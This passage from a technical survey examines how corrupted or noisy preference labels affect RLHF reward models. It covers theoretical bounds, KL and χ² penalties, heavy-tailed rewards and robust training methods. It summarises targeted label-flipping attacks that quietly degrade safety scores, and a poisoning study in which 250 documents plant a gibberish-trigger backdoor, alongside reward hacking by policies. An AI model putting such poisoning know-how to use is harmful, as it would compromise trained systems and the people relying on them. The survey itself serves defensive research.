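against a comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C, for any C of at least 16 that some policy reaches. With C = 50 and a mean squared error of 0.01, that is 0.18. A low error on the data therefore can't guarantee a good policy unless it is low relative to 1/C. For a fixed C the bound does shrink to zero as the reward model improves, so accuracy on the data isn't worthless either.

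Best-of-N falls short of this limit. Huang and colleagues show that its loss can grow like √N times the root-mean-square error. Even with the best choice of N, its loss can be of order the cube root of the mean squared error instead of the square root. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, that means a loss of about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### How much a KL limit allows

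The usual safeguard in RLHF is the KL penalty. For the 1% of answers that are overrated in the example, we can calculate the largest share of the policy's output they could take up at each KL divergence, in nats (natural-log units).

| KL divergence from the starting model | Largest possible share of overrated answers |
|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 3.6% |
| 0.5 nats | 22% |
| 1 nat | 36% |
| 2.3 nats | 63% |
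| 4.6 nats | 100% |

A very tight limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model protects the policy but leaves little room for improvement. Best-of-100 moves at most 3.6 nats from the starting model, by a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). A policy that only gives answers from a group that made up a share p of the starting model's answers is at least ln(1/p) nats away, which is 13.8 nats if the group made up one answer in a million. Policies in RLHF experiments sometimes drift by 200 nats or more.

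KL divergence also doesn't show which answers the policy moves towards. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. They assume that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model rearranges the true rewards without changing their distribution. The KL divergence then depends only on the penalty coefficient β, however wrong the ranking is. At β = 0.05 it is 2.0 nats, and the policy takes 86% of its answers from the top-scoring 10%. Errors among these answers can ruin the policy, but errors among low-scoring answers have little effect. In their calculations, a reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

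### Heavy-tailed errors

The results so far assume that the reward is bounded. If it is unbounded, a KL limit may fail completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of these policies is, in the limit, no higher than the starting model's.

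Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting model. The other 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. If the scores followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

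The opposite result needs stronger assumptions. Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, the result can fail even when the error averages zero at every quality level. In one of their counterexamples, the error is Gaussian for answers of middling quality and zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields only average quality, because almost all extreme scores come from the middling answers.

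Corrupted preferences are unlikely to produce independent errors, since attacks and honest mistakes both depend on the answers. Even Gaussian scores are then unsafe. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. Best-of-N improves at first, but the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

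N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If correct answers score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. So a modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can determine whether a developer ever sees the problem.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to text from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find a more harmful sequence. Developers can also rule out unlimited inflation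 by capping the reward, but the policy in the best-of-100 example fails even though the scores never exceed 1.

### Whether training finds the errors

The calculations for KL-limited policies describe what an ideal optimiser could do. Real training adjusts the policy gradually, and an answer influences each update in proportion to its current probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that, for a limited time, errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training, even if the gradients are exact.

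The guarantee covers only very rare answers. If the features have length at most 1 and the errors are at most 1, the policy is guaranteed to be within 0.1 (in total variation) of the one the true reward would produce after one unit of training time only if the improbable answers start with a total probability below about 9 in a million. For two units, the limit is 4 in ten billion. The 1% of overrated answers is far above both limits. But the theorem does make the first section's example less alarming. In that example, the starting model writes a certain answer once in 10,000 tries, and the ideal policy gives it 69% of the time. If that answer shares no features with others, its probability p at first grows at a rate of about p², so training takes a time of order 1/p to make it common, and a short run may stop well before then.

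Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in the reward model help. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it gave often at the start, and a reward model that underrates this answer can help the policy reach a better one.

### Pessimism

Since the loss bound multiplies the reward error by a coverage factor, one remedy is to penalise that factor directly. Huang and colleagues use a form of the chi-squared (χ²) divergence that equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient. If a policy gives only answers from a group that originally made up one in 10,000 answers, C rises to 10,000, while the KL divergence rises only to 9.2 nats.

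In the first section's example, the KL-penalised policy makes the overrated answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. A χ² penalty with the same β makes it only 11 times as likely, so the policy gives it about 0.1% of the time instead of 69%. But a rare answer that deserved its high score would also become only 11 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm applies this penalty when answers are sampled. It accepts each answer with a probability that rises linearly with how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. With the right β, the algorithm's loss matches their lower bound up to a constant, and drawing more samples can't push the loss above the guarantee. The right β depends on the reward model's error and on the comparison policy's coverage, which a developer may not know. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the same penalty during training.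 According to Huang and colleagues, it also shows that a KL penalty can fail to reach this guarantee whatever the value of β.

Heavy tails call for a similar change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergences, a family that penalises large increases in probability more strongly. They prove that, for many heavy-tailed distributions, limiting such a divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise. To test this, they made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to ten, and judged the policy with a stronger reward model. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. However, all the penalties used the same coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of higher order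 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may come from a stricter limit.

A learner can instead keep a confidence set of rewards and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, as Mandal and colleagues do. If the set contains the true reward, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the comparison policy's worst-case value. The chosen policy's loss relative to the comparison policy is therefore at most the gap between the comparison policy's true and worst-case values. This bound holds even if the data cover the chosen policy poorly.

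In the best-of-100 example, suppose the developer knows that the model may overrate any 1% of answers by any amount. In the worst case, the top-scoring 1% are worthless, as they are in this example. A pessimistic developer would choose N of about 10 and get an average reward of 0.82 instead of 0.36. If the top scores were accurate, choosing 10 instead of 100 would lower the average reward by about 0.08. Pessimism works here because the confidence set includes the actual fault. The set also has to stay small, and Mandal and colleagues' sets grow too large at the size of a reward model.

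### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

Another way to reduce the coverage factor is to collect new comparisons on the policy's own answers, so that the data matches the policy. In the best-of-100 example, about 2% of random pairs from the starting model contain exactly one overrated answer, so an attacker who flips 2% of the labels can control every comparison between the overrated answers and the rest. Among pairs of best-of-100 outputs, 46% contain exactly one overrated answer, and the same attacker can reverse only about 4% of these comparisons. The honest labels then greatly outnumber the false ones, and the next reward model can learn the correct ranking. But new labels won't correct a mistake that most annotators share.

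*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates this process. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators, and much smaller models served as the policy and the learned reward. After one round, the policy's true score fell below zero once it had drifted about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that had already exploited an earlier reward model were hard to repair. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. The simulated annotators followed a single consistent reward and no one tampered with their labels, so the study doesn't test how well fresh labels correct deliberate corruption.

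### Which property of a reward model predicts a good policy?

Developers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Recent studies find that ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of the resulting policy's quality. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did about equally well with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. They did much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different base models or used different kinds of prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. Even the best benchmark's ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO.

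One missing property is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own likely answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if this variance is low, training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but have low variance.

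Variance predicts how fast a policy changes but not whether it improves. In another of their experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward but not in true reward, because its accuracy was low. A corrupted reward model that gives some bad answers very high scores would also have high variance.

It also matters which answers are used to measure accuracy. Razin and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the policy's own answers with one trained only on answers from other models. The first was right on 66% of pairs from the policy and 63% of pairs from the other models, while the second was right on 59% and 76%. A benchmark built from other models' answers would rank the second higher, but reward models of that kind improved the policy less and tended to cause reward hacking.

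Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure to ignore a misranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's current average, since training will make that answer less likely anyway. Across four language models and 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

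Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so it depends on the reward model being accurate at the top of the score range. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task and found that the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average in 59 of the 65 combinations. All six failures were in code generation, and in one of them, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one. Comparing the top eighth with the average predicted very well where a smaller N would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. With 32 answers per prompt, the test also can't rule out a fault in the top 0.1% of answers, which would matter to a developer who samples thousands.

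## How do neural reward models behave when their labels are corrupted?

Most guarantees are vacuous for models as large as reward models, but experiments provide some evidence. Researchers flip a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a reward model on it, and test the model on labels they didn't change. Random flips do surprisingly little damage to the model's ranking of answers, but flips aimed at particular comparisons can do a lot, even when they affect only 0.5% of the data.

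### Random flips and accuracy

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons between assistant answers. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two networks on the results, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Each condition had five runs for the small network and three for the large one, all tested on the same 8,552 comparisons.

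Without swaps, the small network agreed with the human label on about 67% of the test pairs. The table shows how far that rate fell with swaps.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Clean comparisons with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 103,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 58,000 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26,000 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

The last column comes from the theory of random flips, not from Wu. Flips at a rate η multiply the information in a comparison of closely matched answers by (1−2η)². If this were their only effect, corruption would act like a smaller dataset. The measured losses fit this well. In each of the first three rows, the loss is between 1.4 and 1.7 points for every halving of the equivalent dataset.

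Accuracy understates how much the network's rankings change. At 10% corruption, the network ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the network trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation, since two clean networks with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

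Earlier results look similar. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets, trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. Their figures are slightly weaker than this conclusion suggests. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their clean accuracy, but random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71% of a clean accuracy of 70%. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, whose accuracy fell to about 55% if its clean accuracy was about 70%.

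That case also suggests that size alone doesn't determine how much corruption a model tolerates, although Wu proposed that larger models may tolerate more. On the same dataset, Shen and colleagues found that their smallest model kept 89% of its accuracy and their 7-billion-parameter model only 79%, while a version of the larger model already trained for chat kept 93%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on graded labels, which record how strongly a person prefers an answer, from −3 to 3. Replacing a label with a random grade reverses the preference only about 43% of the time, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them. With half replaced, the model's average score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, fell from 84% to 76%. The score was 72% with three quarters replaced and close to chance with all of them replaced. Moving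 every label up or down by one grade at random made no clear difference (85%), as one would expect, because errors that are equally likely in both directions mostly cancel.

### Shrinking margins

As expected, random flips shrink the fitted margins much more than they hurt accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the average margin between the preferred and rejected answers in the test pairs, and estimated that the margin halves at 16.3% corruption for the small network and 32.6% for the large one.

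For comparison with these numbers, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that, in a model that fits the recorded preferences perfectly, a three-point margin halves when 15% of the labels are flipped and a one-point margin halves at about 23.5%. Smaller margins take more flips to halve, but never more than 25%. Noise already in the data doesn't raise this limit, because new flips shrink the recorded preferences' distance from a 50–50 split by the same factor, whatever produced those preferences.

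The small network is within the predicted range, but the large one is above it. The prediction assumes that the network has reached the minimum of its loss, and the large one may not have, because Wu trained for a single pass over the data. The estimate also rests on five corruption rates and three runs per rate. Even for i.i.d. flips, which are its easiest case, the theory predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not the size.

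Like implosion in logistic regression, this shrinkage is easy to miss because developers usually look at accuracy. It also holds the policy closer to the starting model. Shrinkage can also improve calibration. Shen and colleagues found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. On one dataset, where the clean model had been overconfident, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

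Wu found that the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 at 30% corruption. If flips only shrank all margins by a common factor, this correlation wouldn't change. At 50% corruption the labels contain no information, yet the ranking by score had a correlation of 0.39 with the ranking by length. Theorems about fixed features don't explain why a network would rely more on length when its labels contain less information. A policy trained on such scores would probably learn to write longer answers.

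### Choosing answers with a corrupted model

Wu ran a best-of-N test to see whether this matters for a policy. A separate language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest and scored it with the clean reward model. Choosing with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50% corruption.

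The clean model was also the judge, so no other model could have beaten it. The test measures how closely the corrupted models agree with the clean one, not whether their picks were good. It cannot detect faults that all the models share, such as a bias toward long answers.

Wu also stresses that every reward model's own scores kept rising with N, even at 50% corruption. This would happen with any scores, since the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. It is still a useful warning that a developer can't detect corruption by watching these scores.

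In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a better judge, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of a human. It supplied the labels for up to 300,000 comparisons and also judged the final answers. Much smaller models learned from the labels and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels favored the answer that the judge scored lower.

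With or without noise, the best true reward that the small models could reach grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though the noisy results fit this curve slightly less closely. Aouad and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified problem in which the answers' rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. No policy can gain more than order √log M in this problem. With Bradley–Terry noise, some policies still reach that order with a smaller constant, so more data still helps.

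This agrees with the theory because labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model satisfy the assumption behind the training loss. Although a third of them favour the worse answer, none are corrupt as the theorems define corruption.

### Close pairs and easy pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels non-randomly, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or those with the largest (easy pairs). Wu's most surprising result is that swapping the close pairs almost destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while swapping the easy pairs left it largely intact. The small network ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean one after the close swaps, 23% after the easy swaps, and 20% after random swaps of the same number of labels.

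If this is right, it matters a great deal, because people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But the linear theory predicts the opposite. Suppose one feature determines the reward, with a correct weight of 1, and the true margin is 0.2 points in 30% of the pairs, 1 point in 40% and 3 points in 30%. Reversing every label in the closest group changes the fitted weight to 0.97, because those labels were already nearly random. Reversing every label in the clearest group changes it to −0.45, and the model then ranks every pair backwards.

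Wu attributes this to close pairs driving most of the learning, which is true of correct labels. Once a model has learned to score two answers three points apart, a correct label has only a tenth of the effect on the scores that it would have on a tied pair. But a flipped label on the three-point pair has nearly twice the effect of a label on a tied pair. A network could avoid the reversal in the example by learning a separate rule for easy pairs, but it would then get the easy test pairs wrong, which would also lower its accuracy.

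In other experiments, however, changing labels did limited harm or even helped. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added fell mostly on close pairs and did limited harm, although it made those labels uninformative rather than reversing them all. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength were hurting a reward model, and that flipping their labels improved it. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and flipped the 25% of labels that the model disagreed with. A language model trained on the flipped labels did better than one trained on the originals.

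In both studies, the flips probably corrected more errors than they introduced. If Wu's lowest-margin pairs included pairs where the model contradicted the label, swapping them should have helped as well. If they were only near-ties, swapping them should have had little effect. Neither possibility explains the collapse, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Together with the experiments below, however, it does show that the overall rate of corruption is a poor predictor of the damage.

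### Half a per cent in the wrong place

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted label flips at much lower rates. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and scored them on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Flipped labels | Safety, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 1B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
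| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 90.2 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| 0.5%, targeted | 83.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| 5%, targeted | 71.8 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

About 500 targeted flips lowered the safety score by 8 or 9 points, while ten times as many random flips hardly changed it. The targeted flips didn't noticeably lower the chat score, so a developer who checked only general quality would have seen nothing wrong. A second targeted method, at 5% corruption, damaged safety and also lowered the chat scores to 57.5 and 54.5. Scores vary by a point or two between runs for no obvious reason, but the targeted effects are much larger.

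As in worst-case theory, the adversary's choice of records matters more than their number. The theory can't predict the size of the effect, because its linear bounds for a few thousand features are vacuous at ε = 0.5%. The mechanism also differs from the tabular attack, where a corrupt record can spoil only its own entry. Here, flips in 0.5% of the training data changed the ranking of 8–9% of the safety test pairs, none of which the attacker had touched. Because a network shares features between comparisons, honest labels can correct false ones, but false labels can also affect unrelated comparisons.

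Label flips on a single topic can also be hard to detect from overall accuracy. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) reversed labels only on comparisons that involved hate speech. Overall accuracy for two small reward models started at about 66%. It fell by 1.0 and 2.1 points when a quarter of those labels were reversed, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points when all of them were. Language models then trained against the corrupted reward models behaved worse on the targeted topic. This fits the earlier point that average error can be low even when error on one subject is large.

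### When the number matters and the fraction doesn't

All of these experiments, like the theorems, express corruption as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case where a percentage is the wrong unit. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed a fixed number of documents into each training set, meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

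Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples still mostly determined whether the attack succeeded when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

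This is a problem for any guarantee of the form "safe as long as at most a fraction ε of the data is bad". If 250 documents are enough whatever the size of the dataset, the safe fraction is below 250/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed ε is safe for every dataset. The attacker needs the same number of documents however much data the developer collects, whereas one would normally expect a fixed number to become less dangerous as the dataset grows. A larger collection from untrusted sources also gives the attacker more places to insert them.

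The finding is consistent with the theorems. A guarantee on average error concerns ordinary inputs, and the poisoned models behaved normally on those. A guarantee for a particular policy requires coverage, which is missing here because clean text never contains the trigger. In a table, the trigger would be a state with no honest records, and an attacker who adds 250 records there controls all of them, however large the rest of the table is. The theorems in which the number of false preferences must grow with the dataset concern attackers who want to change behaviour that honest data support, which a trigger attack doesn't need to do. The theory doesn't explain why the threshold is between 100 and 250 documents and not 10 or 10,000.

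Souly and colleagues studied models that learn to predict or imitate text, so the number of poisoned examples they report may not carry over to reward models. They note that earlier studies of backdoors in preference data didn't examine how an attack's success depends on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Shi and colleagues flipped about 500 labels, which is a similar order of magnitude, but they used a dataset of only one size, so their experiment can't distinguish a constant number from a constant fraction. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

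### What is ε in real preference data?

Researchers set ε, the fraction of corrupted labels, in their experiments, but its value in real datasets is unknown and published estimates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged as noisy 3.6% of the comparisons in HelpSteer, which human annotators labeled, and 47.8% of those in SHP, which is built from Reddit users' preferences. In *RLTHF*, the reward model's predictions differed from 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries.

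Another approach estimates the error rate from how often people agree. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two people each independently get it wrong with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1−e)² + e². The table lists the value of e for each agreement rate. Shen and colleagues quote the first two agreement rates from earlier work, and the others come from Wu.

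| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People and the recorded preferences between summaries | 76% | 14% |
| Annotators rating answers to general instructions | 73% | 16% |
| Researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF | 63% | 24% |
| Wu's 50 participants and the HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 33% |

(Wu reads the 63% as a sign of 10–15% noise, which is too low on these assumptions.)

If we treated these estimates as values of ε, worst-case guarantees would be too weak to be useful. Even the lowest estimate, for HelpSteer, is about 150 times the 0.024% corruption that can hide one of 4,096 table-like features. Reward models trained on such data are still useful, so most of what these estimates count can't be the kind of corruption that the lower bounds describe.

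Much of the apparent corruption in preference labels may be honest disagreement. If people prefer one answer to another 75.5% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of 1.1 points, two honest annotators will agree on 63% of such pairs. A 63% agreement rate could therefore mean that 24% of the labels are wrong or that none are. Counting the labels that contradict a good reward model's ranking also fails to separate errors from honest disagreement. In the noisy experiment by Aouad and colleagues, a perfect reward model's ranking would have contradicted 33.6% of the labels, although every label came from the assumed preference model. Telling error from disagreement would require several judgements of the same pair, ideally some from the same person at different times.

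Researchers disagree about which labels are errors and which reflect real differences of opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors, but keeps differences in how good people think an answer is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to predict the distribution of human opinion, because disagreement on subjective questions is often reproducible. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences stay ill-defined even when annotators follow a structured protocol. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the 40% haven't made a mistake. If a developer treats their labels as contamination, the contamination rate ε is 40%, and a robust method that succeeds in ignoring those labels removes a real preference.

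Some labels are genuine errors, and annotators may not be much help in finding them. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of the time. This suggests that annotators reviewing their recorded labels would miss most flips, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

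Annotators can also be systematically biased, which is a different problem from error or disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several sources of bias, including a preference for answers that look helpful because they are long, and standards that drift over time. If every annotator unconsciously gives the longer answer a half-point bonus, the longer of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. When one answer is three points better, its chance of winning changes by only 2 or 3 percentage points. There is no small set of bad records to remove, because every label comes from the biased process, though one could describe the bias as contamination with an ε between 2% and 12%, depending on the pair. All the errors favour length, and a reward model with unlimited data learns the half-point bonus exactly.

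Data-processing mistakes can be even larger. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release. Theorems that assume only a small minority of the data is contaminated don't apply to such a dataset. Annotator agreement rates wouldn't reveal a shared bias, because annotators who all favour long answers agree with each other more often than unbiased ones would.

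## Do robust training methods help neural reward models?

Most robust training methods limit the influence of labels that contradict the model's predictions. In published tests they usually beat standard training, by a wide margin when corruption is heavy and by a few percentage points on ordinary preference data. The accompanying theorems explain little of this improvement, because most of them cover simpler models or kinds of corruption that can't occur in preference labels.

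### An error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduced a method called R³M. It gives each comparison i its own error term δᵢ, which can explain a surprising label without any change to the reward model. If mᵢ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, training minimises the average of

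−log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

Without the penalty λ|δᵢ|, large error terms could fit every label and the reward model would learn nothing. The best error term for a given reward model is log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, or zero if that is negative, so the method adds almost no computation.

At λ = 0.1, log(1/λ − 1) is 2.2. If the chosen answer leads by more than 2.2 points, the error term is zero and the label has its usual effect. Otherwise the error term raises the lead to 2.2 in the loss, and the label pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of exactly 0.1. In ordinary training that gradient is 0.5 for a tie and 0.99 for a label that contradicts the model by five points. R³M therefore caps every label's gradient at λ but never reduces it to zero, and a flipped label has as large a gradient as a correct label on a tied pair.

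The consistency theorem covers a single decision with a table of rewards. At most s of the n comparisons have a true error term, none larger than C, and the squared rewards add up to at most B. The mean squared error of the fitted margins over the data is then at most of order

L² × (s + number of table entries)/n, where L = 2 + e^(√2·B + C) + e^(−√2·B − C).

This error goes to zero if s grows more slowly than n, but the bound doesn't shrink to zero if a constant share of the labels is corrupt.

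But the theorem sets the penalty to the equivalent of λ = 1 in the formula above. No label exerts a force above 1, so the cap has no effect and every fitted error term is zero. The theorem therefore describes ordinary maximum likelihood and can't show that R³M improves on it or finds corrupt labels.

The bound is also loose. With B = C = 1 and 1% corruption, the corruption term is 28, although the error can't exceed about 8. C = 1 allows only mild corruption, which moves a 50% preference to at most 73%. C = 5 allows a move to 99%, but the bound is then informative only if fewer than about one label in 750,000 is corrupt.

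Bukharin and colleagues trained small neural reward networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, on three simulated robots. They measured the policy's return as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. In one test they flipped the comparisons with the largest true difference in reward. The table shows the results for the simulated cheetah.

| Clearest comparisons flipped | Ordinary loss | R³M |
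|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

At the highest contamination rate, R³M helped but didn't prevent the policy from collapsing. The collapse also bears on the disagreement over close and easy pairs. Flipping the clearest comparisons ruined the policy here, as the linear theory predicts, whereas Wu found that it left most of the reward signal intact.

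R³M did better when the labels were only noisier. With labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model with halved margins, its return was 0.85 instead of 0.67 on one robot and 0.65 instead of 0.41 on another. In all these tests, the researchers chose each method's settings using the true return, which a developer wouldn't know. R³M also had one more setting to tune.

They also applied the error terms to DPO, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and unmodified human preferences. Another language model compared the trained model's answers to 800 prompts with its answers before preference training. Adding the error terms raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not large. Training a first model, using its learned margins to decide which comparisons to discard,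 and then training a second model did equally well on summaries (62.6%) but took twice the compute.

R³M gave a nonzero error term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. These shares depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of how many labels are wrong. Agreement between annotators suggests that the dialogue data has more errors than the summary data. But the judge agreed less often with the labels that R³M flagged, so the error terms contain some information about which labels are doubtful.

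Other robust versions of DPO followed. According to Yang and colleagues, most of this work addresses random errors or shifts in the distribution of preferences, not flips that an attacker chooses.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If every label flips with the same known probability η, a developer can correct the loss. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss at margin m. Two simple adjustments look similar but have opposite effects:

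- *Label smoothing* treats each label as if it were partly its opposite. The loss is (1−η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + ηm.
- *The unbiased correction* subtracts the expected effect of the flips. The loss is [(1−η)ℓ(m) − ηℓ(−m)]/(1−2η), which equals ℓ(m) − ηm/(1−2η).

The second correction is called unbiased because its loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. In the earlier example, flipping 30% of the labels reduces a 90% preference to a recorded 66%. With many labels for the pair, the unbiased correction recovers 90%. Label smoothing fits 56%, shrinking the margin a second time.

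Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so if a network is flexible enough to score each pair independently, the unbiased loss has no minimum. At η = 30%, it keeps falling by about 0.75 for every extra point of margin, whether the label is right or wrong. The label-smoothing loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 0.85 points, which keeps the network from growing ever more confident but doesn't undo the flips. The likelihood correction described earlier, which fits (1−2η)σ(m) + η, caps the loss on a label that contradicts the network's prediction at −log η, or 1.2 at η = 30%, and such a label eventually stops affecting training.

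The guarantees for corrected losses cover log-linear policies, where comparisons share a fixed set of weights and no single label determines a margin. They also require the correct value of η, the rate of flipped labels. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels and the correction raises it to 103%, which no finite margin can match.

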